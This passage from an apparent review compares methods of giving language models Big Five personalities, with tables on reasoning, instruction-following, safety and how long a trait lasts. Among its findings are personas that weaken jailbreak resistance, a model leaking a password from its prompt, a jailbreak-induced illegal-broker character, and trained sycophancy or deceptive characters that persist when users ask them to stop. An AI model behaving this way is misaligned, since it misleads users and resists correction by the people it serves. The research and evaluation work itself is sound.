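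Cho and colleagues' FATE-5 study made a broader comparison by setting all five traits to random values. The Big5-Scaler prompt came closer than steering vectors to the requested questionnaire scores. The vectors did better in conversation but made it much less natural.

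## What each method does to instruction-following, reasoning and safety

If a model steered to act as an anxious tutor gets a sum wrong, the steering may have damaged the model, so that it would now make mistakes in any character. Or the model may be playing the character well, since an anxious person might doubt a correct answer and change it. The pupil is misled either way. A developer can reduce damage by steering more gently or switching methods, but if the doubt belongs to the character, the developer needs to change the character, for example to a tutor who worries about exams but trusts its arithmetic.

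Researchers can check whether a change in scores comes from general damage or from the trait by steering the model towards both poles of the trait. General damage should lower scores in both directions, while the trait's effect should depend on the direction. They can also use a control that goes through the same process without a trait. Baines and colleagues' control adapter still changed the model's behaviour somewhat, so some of their trait adapters' effects probably come from the training process rather than the trait.

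### Benchmark scores after neuron scaling

Deng and colleagues used NPTI, their neuron-scaling method, to push LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct towards each pole of each trait, then gave it three standard tests. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life. IFEval gives two scores. The strict score is based on the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while the loose score also counts answers that pass only after extras such as an introductory line are removed. All scores are percentages.

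| Steered towards | GSM8K | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.9 | 81.5 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| High openness | 77.1 | 80.5 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Low openness | 73.8 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| High conscientiousness | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Low conscientiousness | 76.0 | 80.6 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| High extraversion | 76.7 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| Low extraversion | 74.5 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
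| High agreeableness | 76.8 | 78.1 | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| Low agreeableness | 74.7 | 79.0 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| High neuroticism | 75.5 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| Low neuroticism | 77.4 | 80.2 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

Most of the losses are small, averaging between 1.5 and 2.5 points per test. They also depend on the direction of steering, which general damage alone wouldn't explain. High neuroticism lowered the CommonsenseQA score by 7 points, while low neuroticism lowered it by less than 1. High conscientiousness raised every score by 0.3 to 0.6 points. That is too little to count as a real improvement, but it suggests that neuron scaling doesn't have to make a model worse.

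Deng and colleagues read the answers and found that the neurotic model sounded anxious and unsure in its explanations. They attribute its extra mistakes to this. The conscientious model explained its reasons in detail, which may have helped because language models often do better when they write out their reasoning.

The model did worse on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA when steered to be disagreeable, careless, introverted, anxious or uncurious than when steered toward the opposite trait. It may have learned this from text in which people portray such characters as poor reasoners. But all these traits except introversion are also further from an assistant's usual personality than their opposites, so steering toward them may disrupt the model more. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

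High extraversion harmed instruction-following the most. The loose score fell by 5.4 points, about as much as the strict score. An extra opening line, such as a cheerful greeting, can fail the strict test but doesn't lower the loose score, so the extraverted model must have broken other instructions too. With low extraversion, the strict score fell by 2.2 points and the loose score by only 0.2, so most of those failures were minor additions.

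Deng and colleagues give no such scores for the prompted and fine-tuned models in their study, so we can't tell from the table whether neuron scaling does more harm than the alternatives. Dong and colleagues' contrastive decoding improved IFEval scores at moderate strength, but they tested different models and personas.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and vectors on the same benchmarks

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared the side effects of all three approaches. They raised each Big Five trait in turn in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but tested vectors only on Gemma.

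The study's prompt included example answers for all five traits, followed by an instruction to adopt one trait "strongly and clearly". For fine-tuning, the study trained a separate LoRA adapter for each trait on answers that showed it. Each vector was the usual difference between the model's average activations on high-trait and low-trait answers. The existing dataset had only high-trait answers, so GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the low-trait ones.

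A classifier measured how much more clearly each trait showed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used 350 MMLU questions from seven subjects to check for lost knowledge and reasoning. Each cell in the next table gives the increase in the trait, then the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
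|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt | 0.24 / −7 | 0.81 / −7 | 0.91 / −6 | 0.50 / −7 | 0.97 / −8 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 0.21 / −9 | 0.78 / +1 | 0.78 / 0 | 0.97 / −13 | 0.95 / −15 |
| Gemma, vector | 0.10 / −3 | 0.29 / −43 | 0.64 / −14 | 0.44 / −45 | 0.50 / −25 |
| Llama, prompt | 0.17 / −2 | 0.83 / −4 | 0.94 / −1 | 0.32 / −1 | 0.99 / 0 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 0.06 / −2 | 0.84 / +1 | 0.90 / −1 | 0.95 / −3 | 1.00 / −1 |

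Handa and colleagues conclude that prompting reduces ability only slightly, that fine-tuning produces the strongest traits but degrades performance, and that vectors fall between the two. The table supports their conclusion about prompting, but vectors look like the worst option. On Gemma, they produced the weakest version of all five traits and lowered MMLU scores by an average of 26 points, compared with about 7 for both prompting and fine-tuning. The openness vector did little damage but raised openness only slightly.

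The evidence against fine-tuning comes from Gemma, the smaller model, where it lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 points for three traits and did not lower it for the other two. On Llama, fine-tuning never lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, and its average loss was no larger than prompting's. The researchers measured each method's changes from its own baseline, so two methods with the same loss may have ended at different levels of accuracy.

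The agreeableness vector lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 45 points, probably because the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Unless Gemma started above 70%, which would be surprising for a model with 2 billion parameters, the steered model did worse than guessing, which ordinary bad reasoning wouldn't explain.

Gemma's loss of accuracy may be due to the steering strength. Handa and colleagues describe choosing each vector's strength by how well it produced the trait, without the kind of fluency limit that Deng and colleagues used. Handa and colleagues say the text stayed coherent but give no coherence scores, and Bas and Novak found that relevance and coherence fell as steering coefficients rose. Weaker steering might have kept most of Gemma's accuracy, so the result is better evidence about these vectors than about vectors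 in general.

The researchers also used two other benchmarks, GAIA and BBQ. GAIA tests reasoning and practical knowledge with tasks for a general assistant. BBQ tests for social bias, here with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". Its score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive if the model falls back on stereotypes, negative if it goes against them, and close to zero if it does neither. The first number in each cell below is the change in GAIA accuracy in percentage points, and the second is the change in the BBQ score.

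| Model and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt | +8 / +1.9 | +8 / −1.1 | +8 / −2.7 | +9 / −0.3 | +6 / +7.3 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | −4 / +22.3 | −6 / −12.4 | −4 / −9.4 | −8 / −6.0 | −6 / −14.3 |
| Gemma, vector | −8 / −1.9 | −4 / +22.1 | −6 / +5.1 | −6 / −29.7 | −13 / −29.7 |
| Llama, prompt | 0 / +13.1 | 0 / +10.3 | −2 / +3.8 | −4 / −2.4 | −6 / −0.9 |
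| Llama, fine-tuning | +4 / +6.3 | +2 / +8.3 | +2 / +4.7 | 0 / +16.4 | +2 / +8.8 |

The GAIA results are weak evidence. Each test was a single run on 53 questions, so one question changes the score by almost 2 points, and Gemma's gains from prompting amount to only three to five more correct answers.

The changes in bias are larger but hard to interpret, because Handa and colleagues don't publish the starting scores. A fall of 29.7 could mean that a biased model became neutral, or that a neutral one became biased in the opposite direction. Oddly, the agreeableness and neuroticism vectors changed the score by exactly the same amount, perhaps because both scores ended at the same value, such as zero. A model that no longer gives usable answers could score zero for bias without becoming fairer.

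### What the "stability" score measures

Handa and colleagues also give each method a stability score, which sounds like a measure of whether a trait lasts. It actually measures how small and even the changes are across MMLU, GAIA and BBQ:

stability = (1 − variance / 10,000) × (1 − range / 1,000) × 1 / (1 + average size of change)

The main flaw in the stability score is that its formula counts accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1 but BBQ in points out of 100. A model that lost 43 points of accuracy on MMLU and 4 on GAIA, with no change in bias, would have changes of −0.43, −0.04 and 0, and a score of 0.86. A model that kept all its accuracy but shifted by 2 points on BBQ would score only 0.60, although most developers would much prefer it.

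This helps explain how the conscientiousness vector got the highest score of any combination, 0.0525, despite losing 43 points on MMLU. That score is puzzling, because the formula gives about 0.11 for the vector's three published changes. Prompting and fine-tuning are nearly tied overall, at 0.0366 and 0.0363, with vectors at 0.0326. A developer can ignore this ranking and look at the accuracy and bias results separately.

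### Which traits affect reasoning

Li and colleagues tested reasoning on a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, after prompting it or training it on BIG5-CHAT. They used eight benchmarks, grouped into social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning, plus a test of whether the model avoids common false beliefs. The table gives the average over the five groups, first for the high pole and then for the low pole. With no personality induced, the model averaged 54.5.

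| Trait | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models reason better when they are conscientious, agreeable, introverted and calm (low in neuroticism), and they point to similar findings in people. The results for conscientiousness and neuroticism are the most convincing, because the effects have the same direction under all three methods and in the NPTI results. The results for agreeableness and extraversion are less consistent. With DPO, the disagreeable model did slightly better than the agreeable one. With a prompt, the introverted model scored 33.4 in maths, while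 the extraverted one scored 56.6.

Neuroticism is also the best trait for separating the effect of the personality from the effect of the method, because all three methods produced models that scored 5.0 out of 5 for it on the 44-item questionnaire. In maths, the prompted model scored 29.1 and the DPO model 22.1, compared with 59.8 for the model without a personality. The SFT model scored 59.4, so a model can score high for neuroticism without getting much worse at maths.

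It is less clear why SFT did so well. The prompt and DPO may have damaged the model in ways that have little to do with anxiety. Or the SFT model may have shown anxiety only in conversations like its training dialogues, and not when solving maths problems. That would suit a tutor, but it would also mean the trait was weaker than the questionnaire suggested. To find out, researchers would need to score the maths answers for anxiety as well as correctness.

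The averages also make SFT look better than it is. Li and colleagues say that it improved social, mathematical and commonsense reasoning for some traits, but nearly all of the average gain comes from commonsense, where the score rose from 53.7 to about 79. The starting score looks suspiciously low for a model of this size. The much smaller LLaMA-3-8B scored 76.5 on one of the two commonsense benchmarks in Deng and colleagues' test. The original model may have had trouble with the answer format, and SFT may have fixed that without improving its common sense.

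Prompts can also interfere with instruction-following. When Li and colleagues included ten example replies in the prompt, their 8B model could not complete the questionnaire properly. Small models may therefore do better with a short description than with a long list of examples.

### Safety, bias and privacy

A model can keep its reasoning skills and still become less safe. Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B with TrustLLM, a set of tests that covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. They tested prompts, vectors and SFT for the Big Five, and publish the results as plots with a short summary of the most notable effects:

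| Method | Effect of raising a trait |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Openness improved privacy awareness, and extraversion improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of input |
| Vector | Agreeableness increased agreement with stereotypes, and conscientiousness reduced toxic language |
| SFT | Neuroticism weakened resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training |

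Some of these effects fit the character. An agreeable person may go along with a prejudiced remark to avoid an argument, and a conscientious one may watch their language. It is harder to see why anxiety would make a model easier to jailbreak. The researchers ran many combinations of trait, method and test, so a few surprising results could be due to chance. The summary also describes different traits for different methods, so it doesn't show which method is safest.

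Banayeeanzade and colleagues' experiments with emotions better test whether the character or the method is responsible. A joyful model refused fewer harmful requests and was easier to jailbreak, whether the joy came from a vector or a prompt. They conclude that this weakness isn't specific to one method, and they link it to the joyful model's strong tendency to cooperate. A developer who wants a very warm or enthusiastic assistant should check for the same problem, although the result may not carry over to extraversion or agreeableness.

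Steering the model toward anger made its language more toxic but slightly improved its protection of private information, perhaps because angry answers are short and often refuse the request. In one example, an outsider asked for a password stored in the model's prompt. The unsteered and joyful models both revealed it, while the angry model refused with an insult. Anger also distorted some moral judgments. For example, the angry model said it was wrong for a roommate to open a juice box while the speaker was asleep.

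Scoring errors make these results less certain. TrustLLM uses other language models to grade some answers, and strong emotion in an answer can lead to a wrong grade. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that when the joyful model was asked about a stereotype concerning crime in Berlin, its answer identified the misconception but included so much about the joy of reunification that the grading model marked it as a failure. Automatic scripts can also reject a correct "yes" or "no" if the model adds an explanation. Some apparent losses may therefore be changes in style, but the extra text is still a fault in an application that needs a one-word answer.

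Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend starting with low steering strengths and few layers, and repeating safety tests after any change to the steering. Developers can't assume that test results from a model without an added personality still apply once they add one.

### How a trained habit spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than the intended trait. For example, Handa and colleagues mention that training on personality data can make a model start using emoji. A more serious risk is that bad behavior in the training examples spreads to subjects those examples don't cover.

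In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, training on legal or medical questions and testing on subjects such as finance. Neither behavior is a Big Five trait, but sycophancy overlaps with high agreeableness.

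The amount of spread followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ *α* + *β* · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a number on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. It turns 16% into about −1, 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.05. The slope *β* measures how quickly the habit grows on the new subject as it grows on the training subject.

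For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. A line fitted to four models typically accounted for 94% of the variation in the fifth model's rate on the new subject for sycophancy, and 67% for unsafe advice. A developer who has measured the line for one set of models could therefore estimate how far a habit will spread in other models, although less reliably for unsafe advice.

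Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA adapter mostly moved a model along the same line. Gentler training reduced the spread only because the model learned less of the habit on the original subject. For unsafe advice, choosing which layers to train limited the spread better. Training only the last three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.37 for home repairs, compared with 0.63 for the first three. The next table shows what this difference could mean, using an invented *α* of −0.5 for both lines.

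| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe repair answers, first layers trained | Unsafe repair answers, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

The benefit appears once the model has learned the habit well. The slope was lower for the last layers in 48 of 50 comparisons between individual models and pairs of subjects. Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers were trained.

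Developers often want a trait to spread beyond the situations in the training examples, so that a tutor trained to be patient in maths lessons is also patient in history. But the sycophancy results suggest that if some examples show the tutor praising wrong answers, it may flatter pupils in history too. Mukherjee and colleagues cite 2025 research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Developers who train for agreeableness should therefore check that the examples also show the assistant disagreeing politely when the user is wrong.

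Vectors behaved differently from training. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with a vector for unsafe advice, the vector had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and moving it to later layers didn't consistently reduce the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to other subjects. A developer can at least apply a vector only in conversations about a particular subject, if the software can recognise that subject reliably.

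## Whether the trait holds across questions, rewordings and long conversations

A developer who has built an anxious tutor needs to know whether it will still sound anxious with another pupil, or an hour into the same lesson. Researchers use "stability" for at least four properties, and each needs its own test:

| Kind of stability | How to test it | How the anxious tutor could fail |
|---|---|---|
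| Across questions | Score many answers and measure how much the scores vary | It frets about exams but sounds carefree about homework |
| Across rewordings | Repeat a test in different words or with a different answer format | It admits to worrying when the options are numbers, but not when they are letters |
| Over a conversation | Score every reply for many turns | It has calmed down by the tenth reply |
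| Under pressure | Ask the model to drop the character | One request to "be yourself" ends the anxiety |

A method can have one of these four properties without the others. A prompted model might answer every question in character, then drop the character as soon as a user objects to it. A model that picks the middle option for every questionnaire item is perfectly stable across questions and rewordings but shows no meaningful trait. Handa and colleagues' stability score measures none of the four properties, because they calculated it from changes in benchmark results.

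Stability across questions is the easiest kind to report. NPTI's trait scores varied from one question to the next about as little as a fine-tuned model's.

### Steadier answers, but not the intended personality

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tested whether fine-tuning makes questionnaire answers less sensitive to the format of the test. Their data came from 2,467 personal essays, averaging about 770 words, whose writers were labelled high or low on each of the five traits. OpenAI's moderation rules excluded about 300 of the essays, and the researchers used 1,652 of the rest for training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and four smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT, and also applied DPO and ORPO to the smaller four. Like DPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) learns from chosen and rejected answers, but it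 doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model.

The models then took a Big Five questionnaire in three formats, where the possible answers were numbers, phrases such as "slightly agree", or letters. The wording around the items changed too. Each cell in the table gives the variance of the answers, scored from 1 to 5, for the three formats in that order.

| Model | Before training | After SFT on the essays |
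|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.86 / 1.65 / 1.88 | 1.40 / 1.41 / 1.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.90 / 1.91 / 1.78 | 1.46 / 1.44 / 1.28 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.62 / 1.68 / 1.76 | 1.33 / 1.38 / 1.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.80 / 1.52 / 1.81 | 1.23 / 1.24 / 1.30 |

SFT lowered the variance by 15% to 32%. Adding half the questionnaire to the training examples had a similar effect. Rajput and colleagues say that preference training also reduced the variance, but they give these figures only for SFT.

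The variance also differed less between formats after SFT in three of the four models. But a model can have the same variance in two formats and still give different answers. For example, a model that answers 5, 1, 5, 1 when the options are numbers and 1, 5, 1, 5 when they are letters has reversed every answer. To show that a trait holds across rewordings, researchers would need to compare the answers item by item.

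The variance is also hard to interpret because Rajput and colleagues calculated it over 32 personality profiles, one for every combination of high and low on the five traits. If they pooled the answers from all the profiles, a lower variance could mean that the model followed the profiles less closely. A model that ignored the profiles would give the same answer every time, so its variance would be zero. A model that followed every profile perfectly would strongly agree that it loves parties in half of them and strongly disagree in the other half, which is the largest variance the scale allows.

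The second part of the experiment makes this worry more serious. The researchers put each of the 32 profiles in the prompt, had the model write an essay in character, and then gave it the questionnaire. They counted a profile as a success only if all five trait scores fell on the intended side of the midpoint. Guessing would get about one profile in 32 right.

| Training on the essays | Profiles matched | Expected from guessing |
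|---|---|---|
| None (five models) | 7 of 160 | 5 |
| SFT (five models) | 7 of 160 | 5 |
| DPO (four models) | 3 of 128 | 4 |
| ORPO (four models) | 5 of 128 | 4 |

Fine-tuning made the answers less variable but not more accurate. Gemma 7B matched three profiles before training, two after supervised fine-tuning, and one after either kind of preference training. Three of the models did little better in versions without the usual safety restrictions, so safety training probably doesn't explain the poor matches.

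Matching a whole profile is a strict standard. If a model gets each trait right 60% of the time, and its mistakes on different traits are unrelated, it will match all five in 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of cases, or two or three profiles out of 32. At 80% per trait, it would match about ten. Rajput and colleagues argue that studies that score one trait at a time therefore overstate their success. This is a good argument if a developer wants a complete personality, but it matters less if they only want a more cheerful tutor.

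The training data probably explains much of the failure. People writing freely about their day don't necessarily reveal all five traits. One student wrote that they "had a blast" on a night out, but mostly complained that living at home made going out difficult. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 labelled this writer extraverted, but the dataset labels them introverted. The prompts may also have contributed, since they described a character as "positive in neuroticism", which a small model could easily take to mean cheerful. Li and colleagues' models, which learned from dialogues written to display a trait, scored close to both ends of the questionnaire scale. The low scores here are therefore stronger evidence against training on unguided essays than against fine-tuning.

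### Fifteen turns with a less open assistant

Questionnaires usually present each item in a fresh conversation, so they can't show whether a trait fades over a long one. Baines and colleagues tested for this in 15-turn conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to lower the model's openness with a system prompt, with a LoRA adapter and with activation capping, which limits how far activations can move in a chosen direction. They picked openness because they guessed it might reflect how willing a model is to play a role.

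With no intervention, openness varied a lot during the conversations. The system prompt lowered it at first, but openness then drifted back to the level of the unsteered model. The adapter and capping both lowered openness for all 15 turns. The adapter's replies were slightly more coherent than the replies with capping.

A prompt's effect may fade for two reasons. First, a 100-token system prompt makes up a third of a 300-token conversation but only 2% of a 5,000-token one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation continues, and that their personas weaken within a few turns. Second, the model's input includes its own earlier replies, so one reply that is slightly out of character makes another more likely. An adapter or a cap applies the same rule to every token, however long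 the conversation gets.

The experiment is small. It covers one model and one trait, which the researchers only tried to lower, and each method had two runs of ten conversations. They also didn't match the methods for strength. If a prompt's effect starts out weak, it doesn't have to fade much before it is indistinguishable from normal variation, so a more forceful prompt might have lasted longer. A developer could also repeat the instruction every few turns, which takes almost no effort.

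### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to keep a model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant. They first found a direction in the residual stream that separates this role from others. Each model answered the same 240 questions as its normal self and as 275 different characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, with five prompts per character. The researchers subtracted the characters' average activation from the normal assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

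Capping then changes the residual stream *h* at a layer as follows:

*h* → *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and *h* · *v* measures how far the activation lies along it. The threshold *τ* is the lowest value the developer will accept. If *h* · *v* is above *τ*, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise *h* · *v* to *τ*.

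Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *τ* is 3.2. For an activation of (1, 2, 5), *h* · *v* is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which is 1 below the threshold. The software adds 1 × *v*, and the activation becomes (1.6, 2.8, 5). For an activation of (3, 4, 5), *h* · *v* is 5, so the software doesn't change it, whereas an ordinary steering vector would.

The "cap" in this formula is a lower limit, but replacing "min" with "max" makes it an upper limit. A developer who wanted a reserved assistant could put an upper limit on an extraversion vector to tone down only the most excitable replies. This would limit the trait without setting it to a particular level.

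Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the values in their collected answers, which they report is close to the average for the normal assistant. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models with jailbreaks that assign a harmful character, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks, including IFEval and GSM8K. They chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests, so a developer might see a somewhat smaller benefit on new tests.

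### Drift depends on the topic as well as the length

Lu and colleagues also measured how far models move from their normal assistant character when no one is trying to change it. Other language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three target models stayed close to that character when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

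The model's position on the axis depends heavily on what the user has just said, not only on how long the conversation has lasted. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Practical questions can reverse the drift. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen 3 32B playing a broker of illegal financial information, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its normal range. It had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

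A trait that lasts for 15 turns of small talk may not last when the user is upset. For the anxious tutor, a conversation about a failed exam would be a harder test than one about fractions, and developers should include both.

Capping along the Assistant Axis is a poor choice for that tutor, since it would pull the model back towards its usual calm. Lu and colleagues found that the axis overlaps with several Big Five traits. They steered two base models, which haven't yet learned to act as assistants, along the axis and had them complete the sentence "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end made both models use more words for agreeableness. Gemma also used fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama used fewer for openness. Baines and colleagues capped activations along this axis in their jailbreak tests. If they also did so in the 15-turn test, the overlap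 would help explain why capping made Llama less open.

### Playing a particular council member for a whole meeting

*Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) ran a different long test on larger models, which played real people instead of showing a Big Five trait. It used public recordings of appeal court hearings in Washington, DC, school board meetings in Virginia and council meetings in New Zealand. Merrill and Srivastava fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters to speak as individual participants, then ran simulated meetings. For comparison, they gave the same models without fine-tuning a prompt with a description of the person, examples of their speech and statistics such as how often they ask questions.

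Merrill and Srivastava used a classifier to predict which character was supposed to be speaking in each turn, and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting. A negative number in the table means that the characters became harder to recognise. In each cell, the first number is for plain transcripts and the second is for transcripts with labels such as "propose motion" on each turn. The numbers are averages over the three settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy.

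| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.18 / −0.14 | −0.05 / +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 / +0.01 | −0.09 / −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 / −0.12 | +0.10 / +0.08 |

The average absolute change was 0.10 with prompts alone and 0.06 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped on GPT-OSS and Qwen, where the prompted characters faded but the fine-tuned ones mostly didn't. Qwen's fine-tuned characters became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. On Llama, the prompted characters were already stable, and fine-tuning made them slightly less so.

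These differences are uncertain because results varied widely between the three settings. The drop of 0.14 for GPT-OSS, for example, has a standard error of 0.16. Scores from a second classifier, which rated only whether a turn could plausibly have come from the intended person, changed somewhat more in the fine-tuned models than in the prompted ones, mostly for the better. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that later turns look more like the training examples, which always included some preceding dialogue.

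The prompted characters faded even though the software kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the growing length of the conversation can't fully explain why. The models may have been copying one another's bland recent turns. If so, repeating the system prompt would help less than it would if a longer conversation had weakened the prompt's effect.

Merrill and Srivastava also removed parts of the prompt. Without the description of the person, or without any system prompt, the models that hadn't been fine-tuned became much harder to recognise and often gave generic summaries. The fine-tuned models depended much less on the prompt and often did better with short prompts than with detailed ones.

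### When a user asks the model to drop the character

The clearest evidence that trained characters withstand pressure comes from Maiya and colleagues, who tested all 11 of their characters on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They added an instruction, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to each of 500 ordinary requests, and repeated this with eight different instructions.

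They compared their full training method with three alternatives: the first stage of training alone, a system prompt containing the character's constitution, and steering vectors applied across the middle three-quarters of the layers. For each model, they trained a classifier to recognise the 11 characters, using normal answers from all four methods. They then tested how well it still recognised the characters in answers given under pressure.

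The prompted characters were especially fragile, and the models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Full training had the best average across the three models and also beat its first stage alone. Maiya and colleagues show these scores only in a chart, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than how much they differ.

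Steering may have failed on Qwen partly because of how it was tuned. Maiya and colleagues set the steering strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, and a stronger setting might have held the character in place but made the text worse. Even at these settings, a judge model found the trained model's answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% of comparisons on Llama, 94% on Qwen and 82% on Gemma. One answer about vaccines, from Llama steered to be sarcastic, degenerated into capital letters and long strings of hyphenated insults. Against prompting, the trained models won 89%, 93% and 57% of comparisons. The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the trained models' teacher.

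Another test checked whether an earlier reply in a different voice would weaken the trained character. The original model answered a request in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for recognising the intended character in that reply, where 1 means every identification was correct.

| Model | After the first stage of training | After full training |
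|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The extra training stage, which uses the model's own reflections and conversations with itself, made the model much less likely to copy the neutral tone of the earlier reply. This matters in long conversations, where one out-of-character reply could lead to many more. Maiya and colleagues didn't run this test on prompted or steered models, so the test can't show whether those would have recovered as well.

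The comparison under pressure somewhat disadvantages prompting. One of the eight instructions is to ignore "any previous stylistic instructions", which directly orders the model to disregard the system prompt. The system prompt told the model to express its traits but didn't tell it to refuse if a user asked it to stop. A developer who expects such requests would add a sentence about them, which might close part of the gap.

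### When persistence is a fault

The eight instructions also mix two kinds of request. About half are for the model to be itself, for example to answer "in a way that feels most like you". A model trained to be sarcastic can reasonably stay sarcastic in response, because sarcasm is now its normal manner. The others are for a plain style, for example "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A user who has just mentioned a death in the family might have good reason to request this. A model that keeps joking after such a request has failed to follow an instruction, but the test counts this as robustness. Maiya and colleagues average over all eight instructions, so their result doesn't show how much of the persistence is a failure to follow instructions.

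They also average over the characters, which include a sycophantic assistant and one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. When a user asks the second to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", it scores well if it keeps misleading them. A method that makes good traits hard to remove does the same for bad traits and unintended side effects. If a tutor trained to be warm also praises wrong answers, a new line in the prompt may not stop it.

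How much this matters depends on who needs to correct the trait. A developer can remove a LoRA adapter or switch off a cap or steering vector, without relying on the model to follow instructions. A pupil typing in a chat window may be unable to change the same trait, as may a school that rents the tutor from a provider and can change only its prompt.

A tutor should stay in character when a pupil says it is only pretending, but tone the character down when a pupil asks for a plain answer. Researchers could score the two cases separately, with high marks for staying in character in the first and for complying in the second, because a single robustness score would favor a model that stays in character in both.
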